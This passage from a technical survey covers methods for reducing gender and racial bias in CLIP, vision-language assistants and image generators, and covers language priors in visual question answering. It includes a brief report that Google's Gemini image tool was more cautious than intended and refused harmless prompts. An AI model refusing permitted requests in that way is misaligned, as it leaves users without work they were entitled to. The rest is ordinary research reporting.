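The rule in the second step is loose, since a feature active for 91 percent of the women and 89 percent of the men would qualify. The mixing is necessary because an autoencoder trained on faces reconstructs other things badly. When the researchers edited the image encoder, accuracy on an easy test with ten kinds of object fell from 99.5 to 59.1 percent without mixing, but only to 97.5 percent with the 60–40 mix.

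An and colleagues compared DebiasLens with the earlier methods on FairFace, using the smaller CLIP model. The table gives the Max Skew scores for gender, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Adversarial prompts | 11.9 | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.7 |
| Projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 52.0 |
| Bend-VLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
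| SANER | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 | – |
| DebiasLens, images | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| DebiasLens, text | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| DebiasLens, both | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |

For occupations, a score of 33.5 means that one gender makes up about 70 percent of a typical page of results. Projection increases this share to about 73 percent, while DebiasLens on text reduces it to 59 percent and Bend-VLM to 55 percent. The order of the methods depends on the kind of query, and the scores for projection and SANER come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little. Results also depend on the test images. Hirota and colleagues found that on PATA's photographs of whole scenes, projection reduced the occupation score from 18.7 to 13.6. A team that tested only on FairFace would have rejected a method that helps on more ordinary photographs.

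### Did the gender features cause the improvement?

As a control, An and colleagues switched off randomly chosen features in the image encoder. With the usual mix, the gender score was 14.1 with random features off and 13.9 with the gender features off, compared with 21.9 for plain CLIP. So nearly all of the improvement in the image encoder came from passing the vector through the autoencoder rather than from removing the features for men and women.

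One possible reason is that the reconstruction loses detail, which would make search results more arbitrary and so lower Max Skew. The age and race features had a clearer effect of their own. Switching off the age features lowered age bias from 95.8 to 83.2, and switching off the race features lowered racial bias from 61.0 to 55.8. In the text encoder, switching off the gender features reduced gender bias and left age bias almost unchanged, which is better evidence that these features do what the researchers intended. A team that uses DebiasLens should repeat the random-feature test and also check whether searches still find the right pictures.

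Correcting both encoders gave results between those of correcting either one alone. In the larger CLIP model, correcting the image encoder worked best, with a score of 20.4 for occupations, compared with 27.6 for the text encoder and 25.1 for both.

As in the earlier calculation for CLIP's two encoders, removing gender from the text already cancels its direct effect on similarity, which may be why the effects don't add up. Removing it from the images too can even do harm. In the engineer example, this shortens both image vectors to 0.8, and rescaling them to length 1 increases the remaining gap from 0.13 to 0.16. (The 0.13 is the earlier 0.12 after rescaling the text vector.)

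Lian and colleagues, by contrast, got the best results by correcting both images and text. On Flickr30K, Max Skew fell from 0.203 to 0.134 when they corrected only the images, to 0.133 with only the text, and to 0.118 with both. Their method leaves part of the gender component in each vector, so a second correction can still reduce bias. But the combined improvement of 0.085 is much less than the sum of the separate ones, 0.139. The safest course is to test each encoder alone before correcting both.

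### Steering an assistant

A vision-language assistant doesn't reduce a picture to one vector. It processes hundreds of image tokens through many layers, so there are many more places to intervene. Activation steering changes the vectors in one or more of these layers while the model works. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes the basic method for GPT-2, an old text-only model. The researchers ran neutral and biased sentences through the model, used probes to find the layers where the two kinds are easiest to tell apart, and calculated

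steering vector = mean activation for neutral sentences − mean activation for biased sentences

The method adds this vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations in the chosen layer as the model generates text. But the average difference between two sets of sentences may not be the change that best reduces bias, so *DSO* (2025) optimises the steering directly to reduce bias. It also lets the user set the steering strength at run time. A company could use strong steering in a recruitment tool and weak steering in a photo album with the same model.

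Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted steering to image tokens in *GGSS*. They argue that projection works better for CLIP than for assistants, for three reasons. Only a few tokens, such as those for the face and clothes, contain much information about gender or race, so applying the same correction to every token damages the others. Projection also subtracts a component from each token's vector, and the shorter vector can disturb the later layers. Finally, a single direction can't represent an attribute with several groups, such as race.

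To find the relevant subspace, they used 480 photographs that show the same people with only the face edited to change perceived race or gender. They averaged the image tokens of each photograph and measured how the average shifted between versions of the same person. The main directions of these shifts form the subspace.

For each new picture, GGSS measures the size of each token's component in that subspace. A gate converts this size into a number between a set minimum and 1, so tokens with an unusually large component get a stronger correction. The method then rotates each token towards a version without the component, by an amount that depends on the gate and the overall strength, and restores the token's original length. The researchers calibrated the gate on whole-picture averages, which may be a weakness. Individual tokens vary more than averages do, so some background tokens could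 trigger the gate by chance.

Sun and colleagues tested four assistants with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They asked the assistants, for example, which of two versions of the same person has the higher income. GGSS had the lowest average bias of all the methods on every assistant, and the difference was statistically significant on three. The largest reduction on a single task was 96 percent. Accuracy on MMStar, a general benchmark, stayed within 0.6 points of the original. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy much more in the earlier comparison, although the assistants and benchmarks were different.

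DebiasLens also works on assistants. An and colleagues applied it to the image encoder of InternVL2-8B, the model that had responded best to fine-tuning, and reduced the share of items with a significant gender difference by 40 to 50 percent. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the usual mix lowered the share from 0.62 to 0.50 and left the score on the MME benchmark about the same. Using only the reconstruction lowered the share to 0.41, but it also lowered the MME score from 1,440 to 1,152.

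### Can the bias be recovered?

An edit may hide bias instead of removing it. The clearest example is SFID, where a simple classifier could still identify gender from the corrected vectors 94 percent of the time. Anyone who uses those vectors could, in principle, do the same.

How serious this objection is depends on how the vectors are used. A search engine only compares their similarity and never trains a probe. SFID left nearly all the gender information in place, but in searches of Flickr30K with gender-neutral captions it still reduced skew from 0.172 to 0.074. Removing five directions took out most of the gender information and reduced skew only slightly further, to 0.070. The objection is much stronger if the team trains another network on the vectors, because that network can learn to use whatever information remains. Steed and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa may be an example.

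A team in that position can remove more directions, repeating the procedure until a linear classifier predicts gender no better than chance. A more complex network may still recover gender from combinations of the remaining features, which is another reason to apply the correction as the last step.

Probes are also an unreliable measure of bias. A probe that detects gender in image vectors shows that the model represents gender, but not that it associates engineers with men. In the engineer example, the corrected text vector has a gender coordinate of zero, so a probe along the gender direction would detect no gender, even though the text still matches the man better.

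### Keeping gender when the user asks for it

An edit may also remove too much. If someone asks an image generator for "a female doctor", gender is part of the request. Hirota and colleagues put corrected text encoders into Stable Diffusion 2.1 and gave it prompts that named a gender. The original model always drew the requested gender. With projection, only 58 percent of the pictures for female prompts and 79 percent for male prompts matched the prompt. For neutral prompts, projection only reduced the majority gender's average share from about 86 to 83 percent.

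DeAR did even worse with a newer generator, Stable Diffusion XL. In the tests in *Bias Is a Subspace*, the generator with DeAR drew the wrong gender for about 89 percent of the prompts that named one gender and almost none that named the other, so nearly all the people it drew must have had the same gender. DeAR's developers designed it for image vectors, while the generator takes text as input, so the failure may be due more to using DeAR in the wrong place than to a weakness of residual layers in general.

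To deal with this problem, Gerych and colleagues suggest skipping the correction whenever a query names a gender, which a word list or a language model can detect. SANER trains its added layer to leave such text unchanged. In the Stable Diffusion test, it kept the requested gender in every picture and lowered the majority share for neutral prompts to about 78 percent. Partial removal also helps, as Lian and colleagues found when they had people check the five gendered prompts whose pictures fitted the text worst. The requested gender appeared in 75.4 percent of the original model's pictures, 74.6 percent with their method and 53.4 percent with projection. Both methods reduced bias on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

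These results answer the objection for words like "female" and "man", but users can also imply a gender without naming it, as in "a bride signing the register" or "an engineer with a long beard". A simple word list would miss these prompts, and SANER's training captions mark gender with explicit words. Teams should test such prompts, especially with a method like DebiasLens that switches off the same features for every input.

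## Changing prompts and generation when data and weights are out of reach

A company that builds a product on someone else's model often has neither the training data nor the weights. It can still change the model's inputs. If it has more access than a chat interface gives, it can also change how the model turns its predictions into words or pictures. It has to apply these corrections to every request.

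### Asking an assistant to correct itself

The easiest way to correct bias in a vision-language assistant is to add a sentence to the prompt. In the earlier comparison of five methods, a request not to judge people by appearance helped somewhat with occupations but little with traits. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, from August 2026, tested two more elaborate versions. In one, a second message asks the assistant to remove any bias from its answer. In the other, the assistant explains which answer options might rest on stereotypes before it chooses.

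The test pictures show people at work, and each has a synthetic counterpart showing a person of the other gender in the same job. The assistant has to choose between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary. The first three columns of the table show how many percentage points the probability of an answer changes when only the gender changes, for the ten most biased pairs of occupations.

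| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL2 | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 74.1 |
| Ask for a revised answer | 24.4 | 13.8 | 18.9 | 73.7 |
| Ask for an explanation first | 13.6 | 7.4 | 14.2 | 69.2 |
| Contrast with a deliberately biased answer | 23.3 | 14.8 | 13.6 | 72.9 |
| Counterfactual ensemble decoding | 7.9 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 74.6 |

Asking for a revision made two of the three assistants slightly more biased. Asking for an explanation reduced bias in all three, but partly by making them avoid some answers. For one picture of a legal secretary, the probability of the right answer fell from 94 to 16 percent, and for the matching picture it fell from 77 to 6 percent. The assistant was now wrong about both pictures, even though the gap between them had narrowed.

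### Averaging over counterfactual versions

Counterfactual ensemble decoding (CED) addresses cases where a model's answer depends on whether the picture shows a man or a woman. The model predicts the answer for both and combines the predictions. A team could do this by editing the picture and querying the model with both versions, as long as the interface returns probabilities. But image edits often change more than gender, so CED instead changes the gender information in the model's internal vectors, in five steps.

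1. Find the directions. CED runs 1,000 labelled photographs of each group through the assistant and trains a linear classifier on the vectors at each layer that processes the image. The classifier's weights give a direction d for gender.
2. Create the counterfactual. For a new picture, CED shifts each vector v to v − α c σ d. Here c is the classifier's estimate of the person's gender, so the shift leads away from the original group. σ is the usual spread of the vectors at that layer, and α sets the strength.
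3. Choose a layer. Before each new word, CED turns the vectors in the middle and later layers of the language model into word probabilities. It picks the layer where the original and the counterfactual disagree most.
4. Combine the predictions. Each word's new score is w × (original score) + (1 − w) × (counterfactual score).
5. Remove implausible words. CED rules out any word that, for the original picture, is less than a tenth as likely as the top word.

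Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.7 and "doctor" 0.3 for a picture of a woman in a white coat, and the reverse for the male version. The combined prediction is 0.5 for each, and it would be the same if the original picture showed a man. If a badge in the picture reads "nurse", the model should favour "nurse" for both versions, so the combined prediction will too.

The weight w depends on how uncertain each version is about the word:

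w = exp(−γu) / [exp(−γu) + exp(−γû)], where u = −p ln p

and û is the same quantity for the counterfactual. This matters less than it may seem. Since −p ln p never exceeds 0.37, w stays between 0.41 and 0.59 at the default γ of 1, which is close to a plain average. Changing γ from 0.25 to 4 moved LLaVA-1.5's bias only from 7.86 to 7.99 points. The choice of layer has a larger effect, because always combining at the last layer left a bias of 11.1 points. Even that version achieved about four fifths of the total reduction, so most of the benefit comes from averaging.

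CED also cut racial bias by 48 percent on average in tests with real faces, and the comparison with fine-tuning showed that it reduces general ability only slightly. But it can overshoot. In the legal secretary example, the probabilities for the picture and its twin went from 94 and 77 percent to 76 and 82 percent, so the gap shrank but changed direction. Bias scores for written descriptions can also miss plain errors. In one published example, the original description gives a female CEO a brown jacket and a white shirt, while CED's gives her a pink and white outfit, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong.

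LLaVA-1.5 took 7.8 seconds to generate 128 tokens with CED and 5.5 seconds without it. Asking the model to revise its answer took 10.2 seconds and was less effective than CED. These times are for gender. With four racial groups, CED has to build three counterfactuals and would presumably be slower. Its developers chose α for each model and benchmark using a tenth of the test questions, so a team with a different task would need its own labelled questions.

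### Instructions for image generators

Many recent image generators use a language model to read the prompt. A system prompt, or standing instruction, tells the language model how to interpret and expand the user's words. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, found more demographic skew in four such generators than in four without a language model. The two sets differ in many other ways, so changing the system prompt within one model is more informative. The table gives bias scores for neutral prompts such as "a botanist", averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. A score of 0 means equal shares for all groups, and 1 is the maximum.

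| Instruction | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Reworded user prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| New system prompt for each request (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt reduced the skew only slightly, so the prompt can't account for much of it. A fixed instruction to be fair made the skew slightly worse. FairPro, the method Park and colleagues propose, prompts the language model to list the stereotypes a request might trigger and then write a system prompt for that request alone. The new system prompt should vary only what the user left open, so "a male art teacher" stays male. FairPro took 1.05 times as much computation for Qwen-Image and 1.23 times as much for SANA. The scores are still high, partly because of how they are measured. With ten pictures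 per prompt and seven ethnic categories, even a perfectly fair generator could not score 0.

Rewording the user's prompt may have failed because the new wording was vague. In one example, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which names no gender or ethnicity. The user could instead request "a female doctor" half the time and "a male doctor" the other half. In Hirota and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 2.1 always generated the requested gender. The user would also have to vary other attributes, because Park and colleagues found that specifying one attribute can increase the skew in others. For instance, "a female civil engineer" often produced White women with blonde hair.

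### Gemini and the fixed target

Varying the people in images by default causes errors when the prompt already determines who should appear. In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people with the Imagen 2 model, and paused it about three weeks later. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that Gemini had drawn racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and had added non-White people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

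In Google's own account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gives two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan does not specify whether the tuning changed prompts, weights or both, but changing either could produce the same error.

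The error follows from using the same target for every prompt. The definition of representation bias compares a group's share with a target πₖ. For a generator, both should depend on the prompt:

representation bias = maxₖ | πₖ(prompt) − E[sₖ | prompt] |

For the prompt "a doctor", a team may reasonably set the target share of women at 0.5. For "the signers of the US Declaration of Independence", the correct target is 0 because all the signers were men. If the target stays at 0.5, an accurate picture gets the worst possible score, and the model can improve the score only by adding women who weren't there. A prompt such as "a doctor in London in 1850" falls between these cases because it leaves the person's identity open, but an even split would still be misleading.

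Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this error in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, using 756 test items that each name a historical event and a group that took part. A language model labelled the participants' race or gender from Wikipedia passages, and two human checkers judged about 93 percent of a sample of labels correct. A picture's race score is the share of seven racial categories that it correctly includes or leaves out. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9 percent with a plain prompt. Adding a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups" lowered the score to between 56 and 57 percent.

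To fix this, a language model retrieved Wikipedia passages about the event before the image was generated, worked out who had taken part, and added this to the prompt alongside the request for diversity. The score rose to 68.6 or 69.5 percent, depending on the diversity phrase, which is higher than with the plain prompt. The method works through a closed interface, but it needs a generator that can follow long prompts. The older Stable Diffusion 2.0 failed to produce meaningful pictures from them.

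Even with plain prompts, DALL-E 3's pictures contained more racial groups than the historical record supports. Mistakes by the face classifier could explain some of the extra groups, but DALL-E 3 also rewrites every prompt before generating an image, which may have added diversity.

### When the rewriting adds the stereotype

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (September 2026) audited this rewriting in DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5. They wrote 280 prompts for everyday subjects, such as "a living room", and submitted each one in English without a location. They also submitted each one in 31 pairings of a language with a country or region, for example in Italian with "in Italy" added. The total was 8,960 prompts (280 × 32) in 15 languages.

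The rewriting sometimes adds diversity. DALL-E 3 turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a White father and three children of three other ethnicities. When a prompt named a country, however, the additions were often clichés. A politician in Australia appeared with the Sydney Opera House and a koala, and a person doing sports in Egypt ran past the pyramids. GPT-Image put a Finnish lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings.

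To measure how much a country changes the rewriting, the researchers converted the rewritten prompts into vectors and computed

markedness = 1 − cos(prompt without a country, prompt with a country)

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland had the highest, up to 0.47. Urman and colleagues conclude that the systems treat the United States as close to the default. Language may explain part of the difference, because the American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline, while most of the others were translated.

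A separate score measures whether the same few words keep appearing whatever the subject. For the Swiss and Nordic pairings, 77 to 96 percent of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet". Some of these prompts were about politics and advertising.

This shows only that the text contains stereotypes. The image model might have drawn the same koala from the original prompt. To test this, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten ones to two open models that do no rewriting, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. A vision-language assistant described the pictures, and the researchers compared the words in its descriptions.

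The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures with both models. The score for repeated distinctive words rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with FLUX. "Kangaroo" and "outback" became distinctive of the Australian pictures only after rewriting, and so did "pub" and "cobblestone" for the British ones. India was a partial exception because the image models added bindis and curry even when given the original prompts, though rewriting also added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

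Because the image model stayed the same and only the prompt changed, this is good evidence that rewriting causes stereotyping. It covers four English-speaking contexts and one rewriting model, GPT-5.4 nano. In a smaller test on Switzerland, in three languages, rewriting had an effect beyond that of the language. *SoS* (2026) also found that language has an effect. More than 68 percent of the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from Finnish prompts contained trees.

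Correcting the image model may therefore not be enough to reduce bias, because a generator that follows its prompt faithfully will draw the koala if the rewritten prompt includes one. A company could remove some stereotypes by changing the rewriting instructions, without retraining the generator.

### Guiding the picture towards a target

Someone who can run the generator can also intervene during generation. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the vector that represents the prompt. Its method, TES, first generates a quick, rough preview from each random starting point. CLIP scores how male or female the person in each preview looks, and TES ranks the previews and assigns half to each gender. For race, it divides the pictures among three groups.

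The full generation then starts from the same noise. TES makes a small early correction to the prompt vector, and it makes most of the changes between 10 and 50 percent of the way through. At each of these steps, it estimates what the finished picture will look like:

estimated picture = [noisy picture − √(1 − a) × predicted noise] / √a

where a is the share of the signal that has emerged from the noise so far. CLIP compares this estimate with descriptions such as "a male person" and "a female person". TES changes the prompt vector to bring the estimate closer to the assigned description, with penalties for drifting away from the original prompt or changing the vector too much. Later corrections would affect only details, because the overall picture is already settled.

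Kim and colleagues tested TES on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 100 pictures of each of six occupations. Their score for gender imbalance, where 0 is balanced, fell from 0.85 to 0.26, and the score for race fell from 0.63 to 0.15. Adding a sentence about equality to the prompt reduced the scores only to 0.42 for gender and 0.55 for race. The effect of TES on image quality is less clear. FID, which measures how far generated pictures are from a set of real ones, improved from 259 to 226 with the main prompt but worsened from 275 to 304 with a slightly different wording.

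The main drawback of TES is the extra time and memory it needs. Each picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2, and memory use rose from 3.6 to 9.9 gigabytes. Since TES decides in advance which pictures should show men and which should show women, a team could get much the same balance by writing the gender into the prompt. Kim and colleagues don't report a comparison with this simpler method, and TES would need to perform clearly better to justify nearly twelve times the computing time.

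A less demanding method, SelfDebias, doesn't need anyone to name the groups. In *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025) generate 2,000 pictures from one general prompt and sort them into clusters by visual similarity. SelfDebias then adjusts the generator's internal vectors as it draws a new batch, so that the clusters appear in more equal proportions. With two clusters, which roughly matched men and women, the gender score for pictures of faces fell from 0.317 to 0.009, equivalent to moving from a split of about 72/28 to a nearly even one. Splitting the clusters further also reduced race and age bias by about 40 percent each, but FID rose from 72 to 87.

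Equally sized clusters are not always a sensible goal. For "a peaceful moment", SelfDebias reduced the share of scenes without people from 62.5 to 50 percent, but there is no clear reason why half is the right share. The method also works on averages over a batch. With a single picture, the same formula would push the face towards a point between the clusters, which could make it look androgynous. Like TES with an equal target, SelfDebias would need a separate check for historical prompts.

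### What each method needs

| Method | Access needed | Time or computing cost compared with no correction |
|---|---|---|
| Name attributes or add an instruction | Closed interface | About the same |
| Ask an assistant to revise its answer | Closed interface | 1.9 times |
| Look up historical facts first | Closed interface and a search tool | A search and extra language model calls |
| FairPro | Control of the system prompt | 1.05 to 1.23 times |
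| Contrast with a deliberately biased answer | Probabilities for every possible next word | 2.2 times |
| Counterfactual ensemble decoding | Internal vectors and word probabilities | 1.4 times |
| SelfDebias | Internal vectors during generation | 1.9 times, plus 3.6 hours of preparation for each family of prompts |
| TES | Prompt vector and gradients through the generator | 11.7 times |

OpenAI and Google returned rewritten prompts through their APIs but didn't show them on their websites. GPT-Image 1.5 also let developers choose the rewriting model. xAI stopped returning its rewritten prompts around March 2026, so Urman and colleagues could not audit its system. Where rewritten prompts are available, a team should save them with the images. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a detail such as a koala came from the rewriting or from the image model.

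## When the model answers from the text and ignores the image

If a vision-language assistant is shown a photograph of green bananas and asked what colour they are, it may answer "yellow". People mostly write about yellow bananas, so the question alone makes that answer likely. Researchers call this tendency a language prior or language bias. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines it as relying on textual patterns memorised in pretraining at the expense of the image.

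Language priors differ from social bias. The banana error puts no group at a disadvantage, and the picture contains the right answer. Tests of social bias compare how a model treats different groups, often with questions that a picture can't answer, such as whether someone is arrogant. The two overlap when the memorised pattern is a stereotype, as when an assistant calls a female surgeon "he". But an assistant that ignored every picture would give the same answers for photographs of men and women, so its measured gender gap would be zero. Making it pay more attention to pictures could increase that gap.

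A model can give a familiar but wrong answer even when the wording of the question doesn't suggest it. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 assistants, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Their average counting accuracy was 91.6 percent on the normal pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. People scored 97.5 percent on the altered pictures. In 77 percent of the errors on altered pictures, the assistant gave the usual number.

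Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the questions hardly changed the results, so the assistants must have recognised the parrot in the picture and then given the usual number for parrots. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the prior comes from the vision side. Their test shows that recognising the parrot in the picture triggers the prior, but the usual number may still be stored in the language model. A team can run the same check on the banana by asking about "the fruit".

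### Three possible causes

The training data are one possible cause. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined the first version of VQA, a widely used dataset of questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions that began with "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began with "Do you see a" was right 87 percent of the time. The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one.

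The training objective is another cause. Assistants learn by predicting each token of the correct answer, and the loss gives every token equal weight, whether or not predicting it requires the picture. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) measures how much the picture reduces this loss compared with a blurred version. In examples from the training data of the assistant LLaVA-1.5, the reduction was 6.08 for "black" but 0.03 for "the". A model can therefore lower its loss on many tokens by getting better at language alone.

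The third possible cause is the architecture. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes the view that text dominates because developers join a large language model to a relatively small image encoder. A result in *Words or Vision*, by Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), counts against the simplest version of this view. They gave assistants a picture along with a false description of it. When LLaVA-NeXT followed one or the other, it followed the description 86 percent of the time with a 7-billion-parameter language model, 74 percent with 13 billion and 68 percent with 34 billion. If the size imbalance were the main problem, the larger language models should have followed the description more often. However, trusting a false description is not quite the same as falling back on a memorised pattern. Deng and colleagues suspect the cause is an imbalance between text-only and image-text training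 data, which would be a problem in the data that most teams can't change.

A better image encoder may not be enough, because assistants often recognise what is in an image and still answer wrongly. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model may fill in "volleyball". The researchers collected cases where an assistant gave the same wrong word with and without the picture, then asked it direct questions. Four assistants confirmed true statements, such as that the women were playing soccer, in 74 to 89 percent of these cases. They rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16 to 30 percent.

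A general habit of answering "yes" could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it, because the assistant rejected the false statements in 53 to 61 percent of cases when the picture had corrected its original guess.

### Pairing each question with two pictures

Goyal and colleagues tried to fix the data. They showed workers a question about one photograph, the answer, and 24 similar photographs, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The result was VQA v2, the second version of the dataset. A model that sees only the question can't answer correctly for both the original photograph and the one the worker picked.

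The table shows accuracy in percent for a model that sees only the question and for MCB, which won the 2016 VQA competition.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2 | 60.4 |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| Balanced, same size | Balanced | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| Balanced, about twice the size | Balanced | 43.0 | 59.1 |

The MCB model lost about 6 points on the balanced test. This suggests that it had relied on priors, although the test is also harder because it requires telling similar pictures apart. Training on the same amount of balanced data recovered only 2 points, and most of the remaining recovery came from more data.

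Training on balanced data made another model slightly more sensitive to the picture. The model gave the same answer to both pictures in 49.4 percent of the pairs, down from 59.9 percent after training on the original data. It answered correctly for both pictures in only 17.7 percent of the pairs, up from 13.5 percent.

The workers found no suitable picture for 22 percent of the questions. Goyal and colleagues give the example "What color is the banana?", because pictures of bananas that aren't yellow are rare. The method therefore works worst where the prior is strongest. Generated pictures could fill such gaps, much as counterfactual images of people do for gender.

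### Changing the answers between training and test

In VQA v2, the common answers were still the same in training and testing, so a model could still gain from guessing them. To prevent this, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged both versions of the dataset into VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped questions with the same opening words and answer, and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. If "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" were in the training set, those with the answer "black" could be in the test set.

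MCB's accuracy fell from 59.7 percent on VQA v2 to 36.3 percent on the rearranged version, and that of another model, SAN, fell from 52.0 to 25.0 percent. Balancing had clearly left priors that models could use, but the drops overstate how much the models ignored the images. If "black" is never the answer to a question beginning "What color is the" in training, it is reasonable for a model to assign it a low probability, so even a model that combined the image and the prior sensibly would lose accuracy.

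Agrawal and colleagues also changed the model. Their version of SAN separates recognising what is in the picture from deciding what kind of answer the question needs, such as a colour. In one example, it correctly answered "green" where SAN answered "yellow". It scored 31.3 percent on VQA-CP v2, 6 points more than SAN. On the ordinary VQA v2, however, it scored 48.2 percent, 4 points less than SAN.

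According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), researchers designed almost all the methods they evaluated on VQA-CP to do well on its particular test set. A method could score higher simply by giving the common training answers less often.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested two methods that train a model to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. The methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1 percent to 48.2 and 49.1 percent, but training the models to rely on irrelevant parts instead gave 48.0 and 49.2 percent. Adding a loss term that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero worked about as well, reaching up to 48.9 percent. All these versions lowered accuracy on ordinary VQA v2. They had weakened the model's priors without teaching it where to look,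 so a gain from regularisation (an extra loss term that restrains what a model learns) is poor evidence that the model uses the picture better.

### Limiting what the model learns from text alone

Chen and Li (May 2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, studied the same problem in vision-language assistants and attribute it to the training objective. They tracked two quantities while LLaVA-1.5 learned to follow instructions about pictures:

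R = log [ p(y | x, v) / p₀(y | x, v) ]

B = log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the question, v is the picture and y is the correct answer. The model currently assigns that answer probability p, and before instruction tuning it assigned p₀. R measures the improvement with the picture, and B measures the improvement without it. R and B rose almost identically, so Chen and Li conclude that the improvement came from text.

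Rearranging the formulas leads to a more cautious reading. If the picture's contribution is log p(y | x, v) − log p(y | x), then

R − B = contribution now − contribution before tuning

Suppose tuning raises the log-probability of an answer from −10 to −6 with the picture and from −14 to −10 without it. R and B are both 4, and the picture contributes 4 before and after tuning. So if the curves are equal, the model hasn't started to ignore the picture, but tuning hasn't made the picture more useful to it either. Some of the rise in B is harmless, since learning the expected format makes an answer more probable with or without a picture.

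The evidence is stronger from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later training stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For the better answers, B rose faster than R, so the picture's contribution shrank.

To limit the growth of B during instruction tuning, Chen and Li add a regularisation term:

loss = ordinary loss + α × | log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ] |

with α = 0.00001. The term penalises any change in the answer's probability without the picture, which leaves learning from the picture as the cheaper way to reduce the ordinary loss. But it can't remove a prior that the model already had. If the language model strongly associated bananas with yellow before tuning, p₀ includes that association and the penalty for keeping it is zero. For DPO, Chen and Li use a stronger penalty that pushes B below zero.

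With regularisation, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 improved on 14 of 16 general benchmarks, though nine of the gains were under one point. Accuracy rose most on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind and visually impaired people, from 50.1 to 54.0 percent. On the MMHalBench test, the share of answers with hallucinations (details that contradict the picture) fell only from 59 to 57 percent. The difference was clearer in descriptions of 100 photographs, where human annotators counted 155 errors without regularisation and 121 with it, though the descriptions were about equally long.

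The DPO penalty had a larger effect. The annotators counted 83 errors with it and 137 with DPO alone. On MMHalBench, the hallucination rate was 43 percent with the penalty and 54 percent without it. The penalty helped less with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model. Its hallucination rate was 44 percent before the extra training, 49 percent after DPO and 46 percent after DPO with the penalty, so the penalty offset only part of the increase. Chen and Li could not test the instruction-tuning term on Qwen because it requires training data and an early version of the model that Alibaba has not released.

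### Does better data leave anything for regularisation to fix?

The bias could still come from flaws in LLaVA's instruction data. To check, Chen and Li added 160,000 human-curated captions from the PixMo dataset to the original 665,000 examples, and trained the model with and without regularisation. The table shows these results alongside those for the original data. Lower is better in the first two rows.

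| Measure | Original data | Regularisation only | Captions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench, hallucination rate (%) | 59 | 57 | 52 | 48 |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with hallucinated objects (%) | 54.7 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| VizWiz, accuracy (%) | 50.1 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 59.9 |
| TextVQA, accuracy (%) | 45.8 | 46.0 | 48.7 | 49.6 |
| MME, score | 1,490 | 1,525 | 1,501 | 1,529 |

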